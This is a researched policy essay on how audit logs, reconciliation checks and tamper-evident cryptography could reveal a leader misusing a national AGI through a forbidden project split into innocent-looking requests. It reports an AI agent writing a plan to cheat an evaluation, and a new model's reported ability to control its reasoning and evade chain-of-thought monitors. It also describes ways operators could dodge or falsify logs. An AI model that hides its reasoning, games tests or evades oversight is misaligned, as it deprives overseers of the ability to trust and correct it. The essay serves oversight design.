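# Audit logs and after-the-fact review of a leader's use of a national AGI

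## The problem: a forbidden project made of permitted requests

A national AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a general-purpose AI system that performs at or above expert human level in most intellectual work, and that a state runs itself or has a company run on its behalf. No state is publicly known to have one. Governments do use weaker systems, and Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that US agencies are adopting AI faster than before, though adoption is still concentrated in a handful of large ones. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, urged a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites that call as a sign that the US government may seek more control over AI development.

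The leader is the head of state or government who can direct a national AGI, personally or through staff. One possible check on the leader is to record every request to the system, make the record hard to falsify, and have an independent body read it afterwards. The readers might not be able to find a forbidden project that the leader had split into harmless-looking requests, and the prospect of late discovery might not deter anyone.

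### From the leader's wish to the system's work

A leader would seldom type instructions. More likely, an aide passes the leader's wish to a ministry or a legal office, where someone writes a request for AI agents to fulfill. An agent is a program in which an AI model plans and carries out a task of many steps, using databases, email and other software, and often handing parts of the task to other agents. One sentence spoken in the leader's office can lead to a dozen requests from people who have never met and thousands of actions by agents, and the leader's name may not appear on any of them.

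The people along that route have always been a check, because officials can refuse an order they think unlawful or delay carrying it out. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a 2026 list of proposals from the AI strategy research group Forethought, gives the example of several South Korean commanders who refused orders in the constitutional crisis of 2024. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argues in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that AI systems could replace such people and would follow a head of state's instructions "with far fewer qualms". He is describing an executive coup, in which a head of state who took office legitimately strips the courts and the legislature of their independence, as happened in his example, Venezuela. Davidson still thinks a carefully designed state-run project could carry less risk than the present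 arrangement, because so little now constrains either the companies or the executive, although he would prefer several regulated projects to a single central one.

A gate is any check that allows, refuses or escalates a request before the system carries it out, such as the model's trained refusals or an official who has to sign. Gates can work well against requests that are wrong on their face, but many harmful requests are not. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, points out that some of the relevant misuse is hard to separate from legal activity such as lobbying, and that searching for a software flaw looks much the same whether the aim is to exploit the flaw or repair it. More generally, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, and Isak and Dressman (2026), in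 *Magnet*, found in experiments that checks that judge each request or conversation alone can miss harm that arises only when several are combined.

A split project is a prohibited project that someone has divided into requests that each look permissible alone. A better gate might take earlier requests into account, but it would need a stored record of them, and that record would be most of a log.

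### The log and its readers

An audit log is the stored record of who asked the system for what, what it did, and when. In a tamper-evident log, later changes and deletions are still possible but leave a detectable trace. The review body is whoever has the right to examine the log, such as an inspector general (an official who audits a government agency and can demand its records), a court, a legislative committee, or a board with members from several parties.

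Reviewing requests after the fact has some advantages over screening them at a gate. A gate must screen each request within seconds, and every wrong refusal stops an official from doing honest work, so its designers have reason to let doubtful cases through. A reviewer who follows a false lead loses only an afternoon. The reviewer can also compare entries from different offices and check whether a request fell within the duties of the person who made it. Hindsight may help most, because the reviewer can read March's requests knowing what happened in May. A request for a judge's published speeches, for example, would seem routine when it was made but might look suspicious after the judge abruptly withdrew from a case.

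After-the-fact review has worked on at least one real operation of this kind. Brown and colleagues recount a 2025 case in which attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against thirty targets and hid the operation by dividing it into innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic later identified the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions. The parallel with a national AGI is imperfect in a way that should worry anyone designing a log, because the people running the AGI would work indirectly for the suspect, whereas these attackers had no authority over Anthropic, which ran the system.

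### Who has proposed such logs

Forethought's 2025 report is more useful on logging than either of the other proposals discussed here. Some misuse may become apparent only over many sessions, so Forethought wants AI projects to log activity and review it afterwards for patterns, using information about each user's role and duties. This review would supplement refusals and live monitoring. In AI research, a legitimate experiment can resemble an attempt to build a hidden loyalty into a model. One solution the report suggests is to allow ambiguous work by default, log it, and later check it against the official duties of the person who did it.

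The report goes further on general strategic ability, the kind of help a leader would want against opponents. Forethought writes that several trusted parties should ideally have the same access as the head of state. If they don't, they should at least be able to monitor any use, and projects should save logs and transcripts and share them with more than one of these parties. The trusted parties could include auditors, the project's board, and members of the legislature and executive from different political parties.

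That comes fairly close to a shared log with a multi-party board, but the recommendations set no retention period and do not list what an entry should contain. Forethought recommends saving a digital fingerprint of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) in several safe places, so that people can later confirm that nobody has changed them. It does not extend the technique to logs, though for work on cyberattack and cyberdefence it calls for strong arguments that nobody can compromise the monitoring system. Its main passage on logging also has the AI project itself keep and review the logs, which is the wrong arrangement if the project belongs to the state and the suspect heads the state.

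In its 2026 policy list, Forethought calls for "comprehensive logging of government use of AI" and for designating the logs as federal records. It also wants suspicious AI behaviour flagged automatically to oversight bodies, ideally something like congressional committees or the FISA courts, which rule in secret on US surveillance applications. Another item would give the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, more capacity to examine AI in national security. These proposals rest on an optimistic argument that AI systems should be easier to audit than human officials because they reason in writing and leave records that other AI systems can search.

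Forethought's list gives each of these items about a line. Federal-record status would have some force, since the Federal Records Act covers recorded information "made or received by a Federal agency" in connection with public business, and the National Archives oversees how agencies preserve it. OrangeSlices AI's *Navigating the Future of Federal Recordkeeping* quotes this wording. But the definition concerns agencies, and Forethought's list does not settle whether requests from a president's own office would count, who would hold the log, or how to guard it against alteration.

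The flagging item also fits a split project poorly, because Forethought asks for flags on suspicious behaviour by the AI. In a split project the AI only completes one permitted task after another, and the pattern worth flagging is in people's requests.

Current practice falls short of this. Forethought notes that government contracts with AI companies often require zero data retention, meaning the company keeps no copy of what passed through its system. The public has even less detailed information, such as the inventory of AI use cases that Brookings used as one of its sources, which lists what an agency uses AI for but not who asked for what on a given day.

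Hastings-Woodhouse's paper assumes that the US government has taken direct control of AGI development, and it proposes seven safety features. None of them is a log of what officials ask the system to do, although a government-run project seems a natural place for one. One feature is a board, with authority from Congress, that could block the training of a large new model or its use in particular kinds of research. Another is internal audit, possibly by a special inspector general like the one Congress created for reconstruction in Afghanistan. Technical staff would report to the board, the auditors and the executive branch about what the models are capable of.

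Hastings-Woodhouse worries that a powerful board would itself concentrate power, and so confines it as far as possible to technical safety, leaving the strategic use of AGI to others. The wider problem of concentrated power is outside the paper's scope, though Hastings-Woodhouse says it deserves serious attention. The paper does list an "internal coup" among five crises the project should plan for, with emergency shutdown or military intervention as possible responses. The drawback of this design is that no one in it has the job of watching what a leader does with a system that is technically safe and follows instructions.

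### A leader, five offices and 40 requests

In this invented case, a leader is nearing the end of the last term the constitution allows. The highest court has agreed to hear a challenge to the limit, and the legislature will vote on an amendment. Both decisions will be close. The leader sets out to compile pressure files, which are collections of compromising facts to use as leverage, on the judges and legislators who could tip the result. The rules of the country's national AGI prohibit this, and a plain request for it would be refused at the outset. The work instead reaches the system as 40 requests from five offices over three months.

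Some time later, a reviewer in the inspector general's office opens the log for those months. She has had no tip-off. The log contains one million requests, and the 40 are one in every 25,000. Each entry gives a user, an office, a time, a stated purpose and a result. Each request passed the gate, correctly when judged on its own. A legal office asked for background for a briefing on judicial ethics. A liaison office asked for profiles of a committee's members before a meeting. Such offices make requests like these every week, and she could find hundreds of similar entries by honest officials.

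She cannot read everything. The system handles one trillion tokens a day, or 90 trillion over 90 days. A token is a fragment of text, usually a little shorter than an English word. If all of those tokens served the million requests, the average request would use 90 million tokens. The average would be this high because agents read, write and message one another at great length before they return an answer.

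If the right entries do end up next to each other on her screen, she might notice that the same few names recur in requests from offices with no common business, that the results all went to one aide, and that the people named will soon vote on the leader's future. That would be grounds for suspicion but not proof, because governments prepare for close votes, and studying the people who will cast them is ordinary politics. To tell a file compiled to pressure them from the notes that any party manager keeps, she would have to read what the system produced and probably question the aide.

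### The chain of conditions

The review can stop this leader only if seven conditions all hold. If each had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, all seven would hold slightly less than half the time (0.9 to the seventh power is about 0.48). The real chances would not be independent, since a leader who can dismiss the reviewer can probably also gain access to the log. The figure only illustrates how good odds on each condition can still leave roughly even odds overall.

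1. The log has to contain the 40 requests. If the offices did the work on a copy of the system that keeps no log, there is nothing to review.
2. The entries have to be unaltered, or the alteration has to show.
3. The entries must still exist when the reviewer comes looking, in a form that she has the right and the means to open.
4. Someone, or some program, has to do the linking, which means grouping scattered entries that served one undertaking. Here that means finding 40 entries across five offices.
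5. A person has to read the linked entries and grasp what they add up to. An automatic alert that sits unopened among thousands of others is not yet a discovery.
6. That person has to report the finding to people with the power to act on it, even if the leader can end her career.
7. Those people have to act in time. The detection delay runs from the start of the project until someone able to stop it understands what it is. Action has to follow before the point of no return, after which nobody can reverse the leader's gain or punish it. If the court and the legislature decide in the fourth month and the inspector general's report arrives in the fifth, the first six conditions can all hold and the leader may still keep the office.

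## What the log must record, and how missing entries can be found

To be useful for reviewing the 40 requests, the log must record enough about each one for a stranger to work out what the system did and for whom, and every use of the system must leave an entry. Engineers largely know how to record enough detail. Making sure that no entries are missing is harder, because a reviewer cannot find a missing entry by reading the log more carefully.

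### The fields of an entry

The closest existing guide is a paper on investigating accidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what the companies that build and run AI agents should keep so that investigators can establish why an agent caused harm. By default, they should keep nearly everything: the complete inputs and outputs of the model and of the filters and other software around it, along with times, locations and identifiers. The table applies the paper's list to the invented case of the pressure files and adds two fields that the paper does not list separately, the authority behind a request and the parent task.

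| Field | What the reviewer loses without it |
|---|---|
| Person and authority | She knows that the liaison office wanted profiles, but not who typed the request or on whose orders |
| Instructions, including standing ones | She cannot tell whether the office asked about a judge's career or his debts |
| Output | An ordinary briefing and a file of compromising facts look the same |
| Reasoning text | She has no sign of how the agent interpreted the request |
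| Tool calls | She sees a finished memo, but not the search of the land registry or the email that took the memo to the aide |
| Messages between agents | One agent passes a legislator's name to another, whose search then seems to come from nowhere |
| Data opened | She never learns that an agent read a tax file and left it out of the memo |
| Model version | She cannot rerun the request, or notice that one office had a version with weaker refusals |
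| Parent task | Thousands of agent actions lie loose, with no way back to the request that caused them |

The first row differs most from commercial practice. Ezell and colleagues recommend anonymised user identifiers, which suits a company with private customers. In a state system, the review body must be able to trace the identifier to a name. The official who typed the request may be acting for someone else, so the entry should also cite the instruction that the official was following, for example by naming a minute or a superior. The software that checks who logged in cannot check whether a stated reason is true, and a nervous official will write "routine briefing". Recording the reason is still worthwhile, because a named person may later have to explain a false entry.

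To fill in the parent-task field, the system gives each incoming request a number, and every agent that hands on part of the work passes along both that number and its own. A reviewer can then trace a single database search back to the request behind it, but no further. The 40 requests appear in the log as 40 separate trees because no software recorded the conversation in the leader's office that connects them.

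Ezell and colleagues want the log to record the exact model release and settings such as the random seed, so that investigators can rerun a request. The review body can also use reruns as a rough check on the log. If an entry contains a bland summary but the same request repeatedly produces a list of debts, the review body should investigate the discrepancy.

### Recording from outside the agent

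An agent can summarize its own work, but the summary comes from the program under examination. It may leave out a step, by mistake or because someone told the agent to, and it may describe steps that never happened.

Software that the agent cannot alter or bypass should write the log. One gateway between the agent and the model, and another between the agent and its tools, can copy each message. Each gateway should record a message before forwarding it, and should not forward a message it cannot record. Otherwise, a disk failure, whether accidental or deliberate, would let the agent keep working without a record.

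The operator of each tool should keep a second record of the AGI's calls, because an agent's log can lack facts that only the operator holds. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a browser agent whose screenshots would not reveal whether someone had accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. Comparing the two records can also reveal missing entries. If the tax authority's record shows the AGI's account opening a legislator's file at 14:02, but the AGI's log has no such call, someone has bypassed the gateway.

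### Written reasoning as evidence of purpose

Many current models write out intermediate steps, which developers call the chain of thought, before they answer. A reviewer would most like to find the purpose of a request there, and sometimes she might. Ezell and colleagues describe a test in which one of OpenAI's agents wrote out its plan to cheat by skipping parts of the evaluation. They also warn that the text does not always match the process that produced the answer, and that developers who penalise a model for such reasoning can end up teaching it to hide the behaviour.

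OpenAI's public position on chain-of-thought monitoring changed considerably in nine months. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* defined monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict relevant properties of an agent's behaviour. It reported that longer reasoning tends to be easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time did not seem to reduce monitorability meaningfully. In March 2026 the company published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. In September it released GPT-6 Astra. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as reporting a "substantial decrease" compared with earlier models. OpenAI means that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about the model's own misbehaviour, according to the passage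 quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The essay predicts that chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably stop being able to do its present job in about a year.

Forkast, a trade news site, reports that models' control over their written reasoning rose from 16.1% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% in Astra. In March, OpenAI had found this control poor and considered that reassuring. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* acknowledges that models of this class could evade the company's monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly tests in which staff told the model to do so. It adds that Astra is less likely overall than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions. It also says nobody has seen Astra conceal reasoning inside unrelated text, so the danger may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning. But a split project consists largely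 of tasks like that, such as collecting a judge's published speeches.

OpenAI's Astra model uses looped Transformers, which pass the model's internal state through the same layers several times so that it can do more of its work without writing anything. In Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), experts said they feared other companies would extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard. A legislature could go further and make readable reasoning a condition of funding a national AGI.

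If an agent writes that the requester seems to want a judge's weak points, the reviewer has a strong lead, but she learns very little from innocent reasoning, even if it is perfectly readable. OpenAI's tests look for misbehaviour by the model, and a project split among agents can succeed without any. An agent told to prepare a briefing on judicial ethics will reason about judicial ethics. The leader's staff could also add a standing instruction to keep the purpose out of the text, although that instruction ought to appear in the log. Tool calls, the files the agents opened and the address the results went to are better evidence, because the staff cannot do the work without them.

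### Work that leaves no entry

A log is complete if every use of the system appears in it. The leader's staff could keep requests out of the log by running an unlogged copy of the model, or by sending the worst-looking ones to a different AI system, such as a commercial one. Or the aide who receives the 40 results could read them over a weekend and write the pressure files by hand, in which case the log would be complete but would contain only the research for the forbidden act.

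Gaps also arise when nobody is trying to hide anything. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which was internal use of its frontier models and frontier training runs, and that it was now widening the coverage. In a state system, someone would also have to judge which work matters less, and the leader may have appointed that person.

To find gaps, the review body has to compare the log with another measure of the same work, preferably one kept by a different body. The most direct measure is computing time. The number of tokens in the log, multiplied by the machine time per token found in test runs, should match the busy time on the servers' meters. Electricity use is less precise because it varies with the kind of work, but the meter can belong to the utility. Network traffic records can show requests coming in and a model being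 sent out. An inventory of model copies lists where each copy is and which log covers it.

Suppose that the national AGI of the earlier example runs on 2,000 servers, each of which processes 25 million tokens in an hour of busy time. These figures are invented, like the trillion tokens a day. The reconciliation for one day might look like this:

| Item | Server-hours |
|---|---|
| Busy time on the meters | 41,200 |
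| Logged work (1 trillion tokens) | 40,000 |
| Documented tests and maintenance | 800 |
| Unexplained | 400 |

An unexplained 400 server-hours a day is 1% of the logged work, and innocent causes such as crashed jobs could easily account for it. If the gap is usually about that size, the check can reveal a diversion of roughly another 400 server-hours a day, which is equivalent to 17 servers running around the clock. The check would therefore catch a ministry running a large secret programme.

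This check would not catch the pressure files. At the average of 90 million tokens per request, the 40 requests used 3.6 billion tokens, or 144 server-hours over three months. That is 1.6 hours a day, 1/250 of the unexplained part. Adding up the whole period would narrow the gap but still not reveal the requests. If the daily errors were random and independent, they would partly cancel, but the uncertainty over 90 days would still be around 3,800 hours, 26 times what the project used. The errors would not cancel at all if the meters always erred in the same direction.

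Checking each server separately would help if the staff ran all the unlogged work on one machine, because its meter would show six full days of work with no log entries, an obvious discrepancy. The staff could avoid this by spreading the work evenly across the servers, at under three seconds per server per day.

Electricity use is a coarser check. At an assumed 10 kilowatts per server, the system draws 20 megawatts, and a 5% error in that estimate is one megawatt, or 100 servers. The meter might therefore reveal an undeclared hall of servers but not a single undeclared rack. Traffic volume is hardly better for finding unlogged requests, because 3.6 billion tokens is only about 14 gigabytes of text, most of which would never leave the data centre. Traffic volume is more useful for detecting that someone is copying the model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes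 up 1,000 gigabytes, so an alarm on large outgoing transfers could catch the copying unless someone carried the model out on a drive.

Finding small gaps requires matching records one by one. The network equipment can number each connection from a government office to the AGI, and a program can look for the matching log entry. This can reveal a single missing entry, even if the AGI did very little work during that connection. Inspectors can also work backwards from results. If every document the system produces carries the number of its log entry, an inspector who finds a profile of a judge with no number, or with a number missing from the log, has a reason to investigate. Both methods assume that the staff used the official route. A list of connections from government networks to outside AI services would reveal some of the other use, but it would miss an aide's personal phone, and no meter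 would record work the aide did privately at the weekend.

### What governments record now

Current practice falls far short of this, even where nobody has a motive to hide anything. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a large public health system, gives its staff two general-purpose chat tools. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (June 2026) found "no means to measure" how widely staff used them for clinical care and documentation.

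The inspectors relied on indirect evidence. They counted people on the department's internal discussion sites about AI, one of which had 10,997 active users in 90 days. They also examined 135 prompts that staff had uploaded to a sharing application built by two employees, and classed 79 as clinical, mostly for drafting notes. Staff were willing to show these prompts to colleagues, so a similar sample would not help detect a split project. The inspectors then searched the department's patient-safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 submissions a year, and found no mention of AI. That result is weak evidence of safety, because the department cannot identify records that staff made with AI, and a safety manager may file an incident under the patient's outcome without mentioning the tool.

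VA leaders compared the tools to search engines and did not class them as high-impact, so the safeguards for high-impact AI did not apply. The department has since agreed to act, in one case only "in principle", with a target date of April 2027.

US agencies have to list their uses of AI and publish the list when practicable. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026) reports that the descriptions are typically one sentence long. Detail matters in the Department of Homeland Security's list for 2025 because law enforcement was the most common use, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

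In *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (October 2026), Levinson-Waldman and Stafford accused the Department of Homeland Security of failing to meet even the government's minimal transparency standards. According to the summary in EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026), they argue that the public cannot assess the risks of particular systems from what the department publishes. The Government Accountability Office had found in February that the inventory contained the required information. Both can be right about the fields, because a completed field may contain almost no information. When asked about monitoring for harm to civil rights by a face-matching app, the department answered, "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established," but gave no results.

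EconoTimes also recalls an audit in which the DHS inspector general found 66 uses that were on the department's internal inventory but had been left out of public reporting without formal justification. This check compared two lists, much as the reconciliation described above compares two meters, and it would have missed any use absent from both. Comparing successive editions of the public list can also reveal gaps. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* found that the July 2026 edition gave a start date of June 2025 for a translation tool that the previous edition had listed as not yet deployed. The department had also removed one tool's entry without explanation and erased safeguard information from others. An inventory of model copies should therefore keep its old editions and require a reason for each deletion.

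Entries can also be lost lawfully, through exemptions. FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* reports that the department's chief AI officer may now waive any requirement of its AI directive, including the list of prohibited uses. The directive says that waivers must be consistent with law. A critic at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objects that they need no independent review, notice to Congress or expiry date. If a national AGI had a similar rule, a signed waiver of the logging requirement would let the leader avoid the log without needing a secret copy. The waiver itself should therefore be logged and sent to the review body at once.

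The European Union comes closest to a general legal duty to keep logs. Article 12 of its AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that others can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. The article doesn't specify what the log must contain for most of these systems, but for remote biometric identification it must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. These requirements are not yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the revised start dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, 2 August 2028.

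The Act's logging duty for high-risk systems might not apply to a national AGI. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on what it is for, so a general-purpose system does not qualify merely because it is powerful. The Act also excludes systems that a state uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A system that drafts both tax guidance and intelligence summaries would have trouble qualifying for this exclusion. A separate copy reserved for the security services could easily qualify, and the Act would then require no log of what that copy did.

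## How a log reveals tampering

Suppose all 40 requests did reach the log. In the second month, the aide who has been collecting the results hears that the inspector general is hiring, and asks the agency that runs the AGI to delete some entries and reword others. In an ordinary database, an administrator could do this in minutes without leaving a trace. Cryptography can let someone outside the agency detect the change, though not prevent it, if that person received a hash of the log, a few dozen bytes long, after the entries were logged and before they were changed.

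### Hashes and chains

A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short number, the file's hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, always produces a 32-byte hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one comma in the file gives a completely different one. Nobody has publicly shown a practical way to produce two files with the same SHA-256 hash. Someone who kept the hash of a log entry in March can therefore check in June that the entry hasn't changed, without having kept a copy of the entry.

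A hash chain extends this to a whole log. The logging software hashes the first entry, then hashes that result together with the second entry, and so on. If H is the hash function, the value after entry *n* is

C(*n*) = H( C(*n* − 1), entry *n* )

The last value depends on the wording and order of every entry, so it can serve as a log commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the log's contents at a given moment. The agency also digitally signs each commitment by attaching a number that only the holder of a secret key could have produced but anyone can check.

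The chain alone does not protect the log against the agency. Hash functions are public, so an administrator who rewords entry 400,000 can recompute the 600,000 links after it in seconds and sign the new result. The altered log would be internally consistent, so only someone who had kept an earlier commitment out of the administrator's reach would see that the hashes no longer match.

Chains also take a lot of work to check. To confirm that entry 400,000 is in a log of a million entries, an outsider has to verify every later link.

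### A tree of hashes

In a Merkle tree, the software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, remains at the top. The root is the commitment. For eight entries the tree looks like this:

```
                        root
               /                    \
          h1234                      h5678
         /     \                    /     \
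      h12       h34              h56       h78
      / \       / \              / \       / \
    h1   h2   h3   h4          h5   h6   h7   h8
    |    |    |    |           |    |    |    |
    1    2    3    4           5    6    7    8     entries
```

Here h3 is the hash of entry 3, h34 is the hash of h3 and h4 together, and h1234 is the hash of h12 and h34 together.

Suppose the reviewer already has the root and the agency hands her entry 3. To prove the entry is in the log, the agency also sends her h4, h12 and h5678. She hashes the entry to get h3, combines that with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34 to get h1234, and combines h1234 with h5678. If the result matches her root, entry 3 was in the log, in exactly these words, when the agency issued that root. To pass off a reworded entry, the agency would have to find different inputs that produce the same root, which nobody knows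 how to do.

Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. A million entries fit into 20 levels, because 2 to the power of 20 is 1,048,576. An inclusion proof therefore needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. If the log also had a separate entry for each of 5,000 agent actions per request, it would hold five billion entries, but the proof would grow only to 33 hashes.

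The agency can also prove that today's log extends yesterday's. Suppose the log had six entries yesterday and has eight today. The agency sends a checker h1234, h56 and h78. The checker hashes h1234 with h56, which should give yesterday's root. The checker then hashes h56 with h78, and hashes h1234 with the result, which should give today's root. If both roots match, the first six entries cannot have changed overnight, because both calculations use the same h1234 and h56.

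A witness is an independent party that stores log commitments and runs this check on each new one. The witness never sees an entry, and the commitments reveal little more than the number of entries, so a witness to a log of state secrets would need no security clearance. An opposition party, a university or a foreign court could serve as one.

### What a tree log costs to run

In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) adapted Merkle trees, long used for fixed collections of data, to a growing log run by an untrusted operator. Efficient tree logs are largely based on this design. To test it, they replayed four million events from 13 servers in their department 20 times, producing a log of 80 million events. Proving that a randomly chosen event was in the log might take 800 megabytes with a hash chain, but it took about 3 kilobytes with their prototype.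 These proofs were larger than the number of hashes alone would suggest, partly because they also included search labels and a second path through the tree.

On a single processor core, the prototype added 1,750 events a second. It spent 83% of that time signing commitments, and Crosby and Wallach calculated that moving the signing to other hardware would raise the rate to 10,500. Producing proofs for old events scattered across the log was much slower, at only 32 a second, because it had to fetch the data from disk. Five billion agent actions over 90 days would average about 640 a second, so even this 2009 prototype could have kept up with the invented AGI on an average day.

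If the reviewer does not hold the log, she has to ask the agency to search it, and the agency could leave out awkward results. Crosby and Wallach also have a method for detecting such omissions. Their software labels each entry and combines the labels on the way up the tree, so that every branch has a summary of the labels below it. The agency can then prove that it has returned every entry with a given label, because any branch it left out must have a summary without that label. A label for "names a judge" would have been very useful in the case of the pressure files. But the designers have to choose the labels before the log begins, and the software that adds an entry has to label it correctly.

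### Destroying keys to protect earlier entries

An entry is safe only once a commitment that covers it has left the agency. If the agency sends out commitments every hour, an intruder who breaks into the logging machine can rewrite up to an hour's entries. Forward security reduces this exposure by having the machine repeatedly replace its secret key and destroy the old one, so an intruder who steals the current key cannot use it to forge earlier records.

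Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, describe a way to do this that takes little computation, and their conference paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, gives the steps. The logging machine starts with a secret key that it shares with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry, it uses the current key to calculate a seal over the latest link of a hash chain. It then hashes the key to get the next key and erases the old one. An intruder who arrives after entry 5,000 finds only the key for entry 5,001. Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so the intruder cannot recover the earlier keys or reseal an earlier entry after altering it. The trusted machine kept the first key and can derive all the others to check every seal.

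Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that once an intruder has taken over a machine, it will log whatever the intruder wants. Their method can't prevent deletions, and can reveal them only when the log next reaches the trusted machine. Where a fast and reliable link to the trusted machine is always available, they consider it simpler to send every entry there immediately. A national AGI's data centre would surely have such a link, so forward security would be useful mainly during outages.

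The method also depends on the logging machine being secure at first and the intruder coming later. That may not hold for a leader. If the agency has worked for the leader from the first day, its staff can copy each key before the machine erases it. Whoever runs the trusted machine has the first key, so they could forge seals too. Crosby and Wallach assume that the operator may be dishonest throughout, and they rely on constant outside checks instead.

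### Different logs for different reviewers

A dishonest agency could keep two logs. It would show the five offices a log containing their 40 requests, and show the inspector general a log with harmless entries in place of those requests. Both logs would grow properly and have valid signatures, and every proof that the offices or the inspector general asked for would succeed, so neither could discover the deception alone.

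If the agency showed different logs to two overseers, they could discover it by comparing commitments. If the liaison office and the inspector general hold different signed roots for the first 800,000 entries, the two signatures prove that the agency signed incompatible histories. The agency could not merge the histories later, because no log can extend both. To avoid discovery, it would have to keep the two offices from ever comparing roots.

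Crosby and Wallach therefore require every client that adds an entry to pass the resulting commitment to auditors immediately. Either the auditors exchange the commitments they receive, which engineers call gossip, or the operator publishes each commitment where everyone sees the same one. Each auditor can skip some commitments as long as another auditor checks them, but at least one auditor has to be incorruptible. In the invented case, the liaison office's staff might prefer not to pass on the commitments, so their software should do it automatically.

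Certificate Transparency is the working precedent. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it relies on a certificate, a file in which a certification authority vouches for the site's identity. If an authority issues a certificate to an impostor, the impostor can pose as the bank. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies public logs of certificates that anyone can audit or search for suspicious certificates. A log issues signed timestamps as receipts. According to the Internet Engineering Task Force's 2021 draft of the same standard, anyone who has seen a receipt can later demand an inclusion proof, which shows that the certificate is in the log. Failure to supply the proof is evidence that the log is not operating correctly. The system protects billions of certificates, according to Zhang's *Right to History* (2026).

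Laurie and colleagues intend that browsers will eventually refuse any certificate that is not in a log, which would effectively force certificate authorities to log every certificate. A government could copy this rule. For example, the tax authority's database could refuse any call from the AGI that lacked a receipt from the log, so the AGI's agents could not open a legislator's tax file without the request being logged.

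The readership of certificate logs would be much harder to copy. Those logs are public, so a bank can search them for certificates issued in its own name, but a judge could not search a secret log of a leader's AGI requests for ones about her debts. Witnesses could confirm every hour that the secret log was intact even if nobody with a personal reason to read it had access.

### Tamper-evident logs for AI agents

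Several 2026 projects apply these methods to AI agents. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) presents a prototype that keeps a structured record of each action, including what the model proposed, who approved it, what it changed and which agent delegated the work. The record leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because model providers may prohibit customers from logging it.

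The recorder chains the records, groups every 100 into a Merkle tree, and chains the trees' roots. It then publishes each chained root on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain and no single party can easily rewrite. The blockchain in effect replaces a witness. Bindschaedler and colleagues think this is worth the trouble mainly when the parties have not agreed in advance on whom to trust, which might well be true of a leader and an opposition.

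The median time to record an action was 47.6 microseconds (millionths of a second), and each record took up 512 bytes, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. Every hundredth action took around 30 milliseconds because the software had to prepare and sign a blockchain transaction. Even including those slow actions, the average rate was nearly 3,000 actions a second. At the fees the team assumed for a low-cost blockchain network, publishing a root once a minute would cost about three dollars a day.

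For the tamper tests, the team attacked a log of 10,000 synthetic actions at ten positions. The table gives the share of attacks that each version of the system detected. Each column adds a layer to the one before it.

| Attack | Plain log | Hash chain | Merkle trees | Public roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
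| Show a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed changes to the last entry because no later entry followed to reveal them. No version detected a second log until there was a public root to compare it with, as in the case of the liaison office and the inspector general.

These figures come only from the team's own tests, using attacks the team wrote. The team used its real data, 38 actions by a coding agent, only to check the overhead. The mathematics predicts perfect scores, so these results mainly confirm that the software works as designed. An operator working for the leader would probably use a different attack, such as delaying the publication of a root until staff had finished editing the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge this and note that someone would have to check that the roots appear on time.

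The structured records also made searching easier. In a simulated incident, a text search of the plain log for safety checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search of the structured fields returned just that one. The team planted the incident and chose the queries, so a reviewer searching a million real requests should not expect such accurate results.

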